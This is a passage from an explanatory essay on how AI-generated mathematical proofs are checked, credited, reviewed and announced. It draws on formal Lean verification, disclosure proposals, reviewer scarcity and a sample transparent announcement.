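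That second check may be useful even if it makes mistakes. Suppose one submission in twenty has a description that claims more than its Lean theorem, and the language model catches 80% of these without rejecting any good submissions. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 have a misleading description and 10 of those get through, so about 1% of the registered descriptions are misleading instead of 5%. (These rates are invented; Tao gives none.) For a famous theorem, a reader would also want a specialist to compare the description with the Lean theorem.

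An accurate entry can also mislead readers who see only the paper's title. OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture has a Lean proof of one corollary. A company could register that corollary with a truthful description, and readers might still think a computer had checked the conjecture. The advisory group suggests publishing data that link each numbered result in a paper to its formal version, which would make this mistake easier to spot.

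Tao stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal. Nobody there assesses whether a theorem is new or interesting, and an entry doesn't show how many other proofs the author's system got wrong. Once a proof has passed a check this strict, those failures hardly matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they matter a great deal to one who wants to know how well the system is likely to do next time.

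### Recording who did what

The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Peter Woit of Columbia University suggested borrowing a rule from experimental science. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) argues that mathematicians who use AI agents should publish a detailed account of how they used them alongside the proof. For the Navier–Stokes result, Woit wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, what prompts it had given the agents, and when. He thought this would help others use the same methods and would settle questions about who was first.

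In February 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a standard way of reporting AI results in mathematics. They suggested rating each result separately for how independently the AI had worked and how significant the mathematics was. They also proposed "human–AI interaction cards", which would set out the important exchanges between the researchers and the model.

A card like this would have helped with OpenAI's First Proof submissions, where experts gave feedback during the work. Readers could give the model most of the credit if the card showed that an expert had only asked for more detail, but should give it much less if the expert had pointed out that a lemma was false and suggested another. The rating alone would be less informative, because the company would presumably choose it and has a reason to describe its model as independent. Neither the rating nor the card shows whether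 the proof is correct or how many other conversations failed.

Some commenters on Woit's post thought he was asking too much. One pointed out that a proof checked by computer is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody expects human mathematicians to document their moments of inspiration. Another doubted that outsiders could repeat the work even with all the prompts, since few people have $10 million to spend on computing. Woit replied that his proposal was meant to help mathematicians understand what the new tools were doing, not to make results reproducible.

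The comparison with human inspiration works if the only question is whether the theorem is true. But companies also present these results as evidence of what their models can do, so how the model reached the proof is part of the claim, and readers need some evidence for it.

### Secrecy, delay and too few reviewers

A company may have good commercial reasons to keep secret its prompts or the way it organises thousands of agents. But the teacher most needs the names of the reviewers, the pages they read and the number of failed attempts, and competitors would learn very little from these about how to build the model. The number of failures might embarrass the company, but it isn't a trade secret in the way a training method is.

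One of Woit's commenters objected that mathematicians have no power over AI companies, so their rules will achieve nothing. OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts in August but did in October, after the advisory group had asked for it, which gives some reason for hope. But this is a single case, and OpenAI ignored the group's request to stop using unreleased models.

Expert reviewers are also scarce. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes a "massive explosion of mathematical outputs" and imagines a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI has become far better at mathematics than people. He meant this as an illustration of where existing trends could lead, not as a prediction.

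An outside group can estimate how reliable a large release is by reviewing a random sample of its papers. Suppose the group picked 60 of OpenAI's manuscripts at random and had two reviewers each spend a week on every one. That would take about 2.3 person-years, compared with nearly 28 for all 722. If the reviewers found no errors, and would have caught any that were there, readers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the manuscripts were wrong, though they wouldn't know which ones.

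Even this much reviewing requires money and rewards for reviewers. The advisory group wants AI companies to pay for the work of understanding their results, and existing non-profit institutions to decide who gets the money. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended that universities change what they reward as the value of different kinds of scholarly work changes. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends using formal proofs to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the shared libraries those proofs rely on.

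Requiring more checks before publication could keep true results from people who would use them. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that the aim should be to expand public mathematical knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He sees no point in preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

Others objected to the October release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) describes the publication of over 700 files at once as a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and complains that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) compares that complaint to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan who had wanted his new identities. But Aaronson also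 wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better.

The advisory group's rules avoid most of this conflict, because they don't make readers wait for a complete check. The group wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible. If a formal proof would take too long, the company should publish the paper and say the formal proof is unfinished. Specialists can then start looking for mistakes, and everyone else knows to be careful.

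Readers are worst off when they hear about a result but can't see it. They were in that position for the fifteen days between OpenAI's announcement of more than 100 solutions and its October release. The problem came up again later that month, when theHigherGeometer passed on the group's request for the immediate release of further work. OpenAI had said it was waiting for a Lean proof, but by its own account the proof was now complete, so the group saw no scientific reason to wait longer.

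### Whether more information helps

Disclosure could also make readers more trusting without making them better at telling right results from wrong ones. Suppose 60% of a company's results are right, and readers give each one a 60% probability of being right. The company then discloses the number of agents, the hours of computing and a long account of the model's reasoning, and readers raise every estimate to 80%. Their discrimination is still 50%, no better than chance, and they are now too trusting.

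No published experiment seems to have tested this with announcements of proofs. But in quiz experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations misled people and honest expressions of doubt helped them, which suggests that the kind of information matters more than the amount.

Companies could test announcement formats before choosing one by showing people announcements of results that specialists already know to be right or wrong, and asking how likely each result is to be right. A good format would raise the estimates for the right results and lower them for the wrong ones. A format that raised both equally would make announcements more persuasive without helping readers tell which results are right.

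Until somebody runs such a test, a sensible approach is to put the facts about the check in the announcement and the rest in the repository. In the example below, the company that proved the doughnut colouring conjecture does this. It says "proposed proof" instead of "solved", and mentions the unread appendix before the model's record. It leaves out the prompts and costs because they wouldn't help the teacher decide whether to believe the theorem.

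> Our model Atlas has produced a 40-page proposed proof of the doughnut colouring conjecture. Outside reviewers have checked most of it. Hartley read pages 1 to 28 line by line and found no errors. Novak reran the computer search on pages 29 to 36 and got the same result. Nobody outside the company has read the appendix on pages 37 to 40, which the proof depends on. There is no Lean proof. We asked only these two reviewers, and neither has received money from us. We gave Atlas 50 open colouring problems. It produced this proof and two others in which our staff found errors. A university library hosts the proof, the code and both reviewers' full reports.
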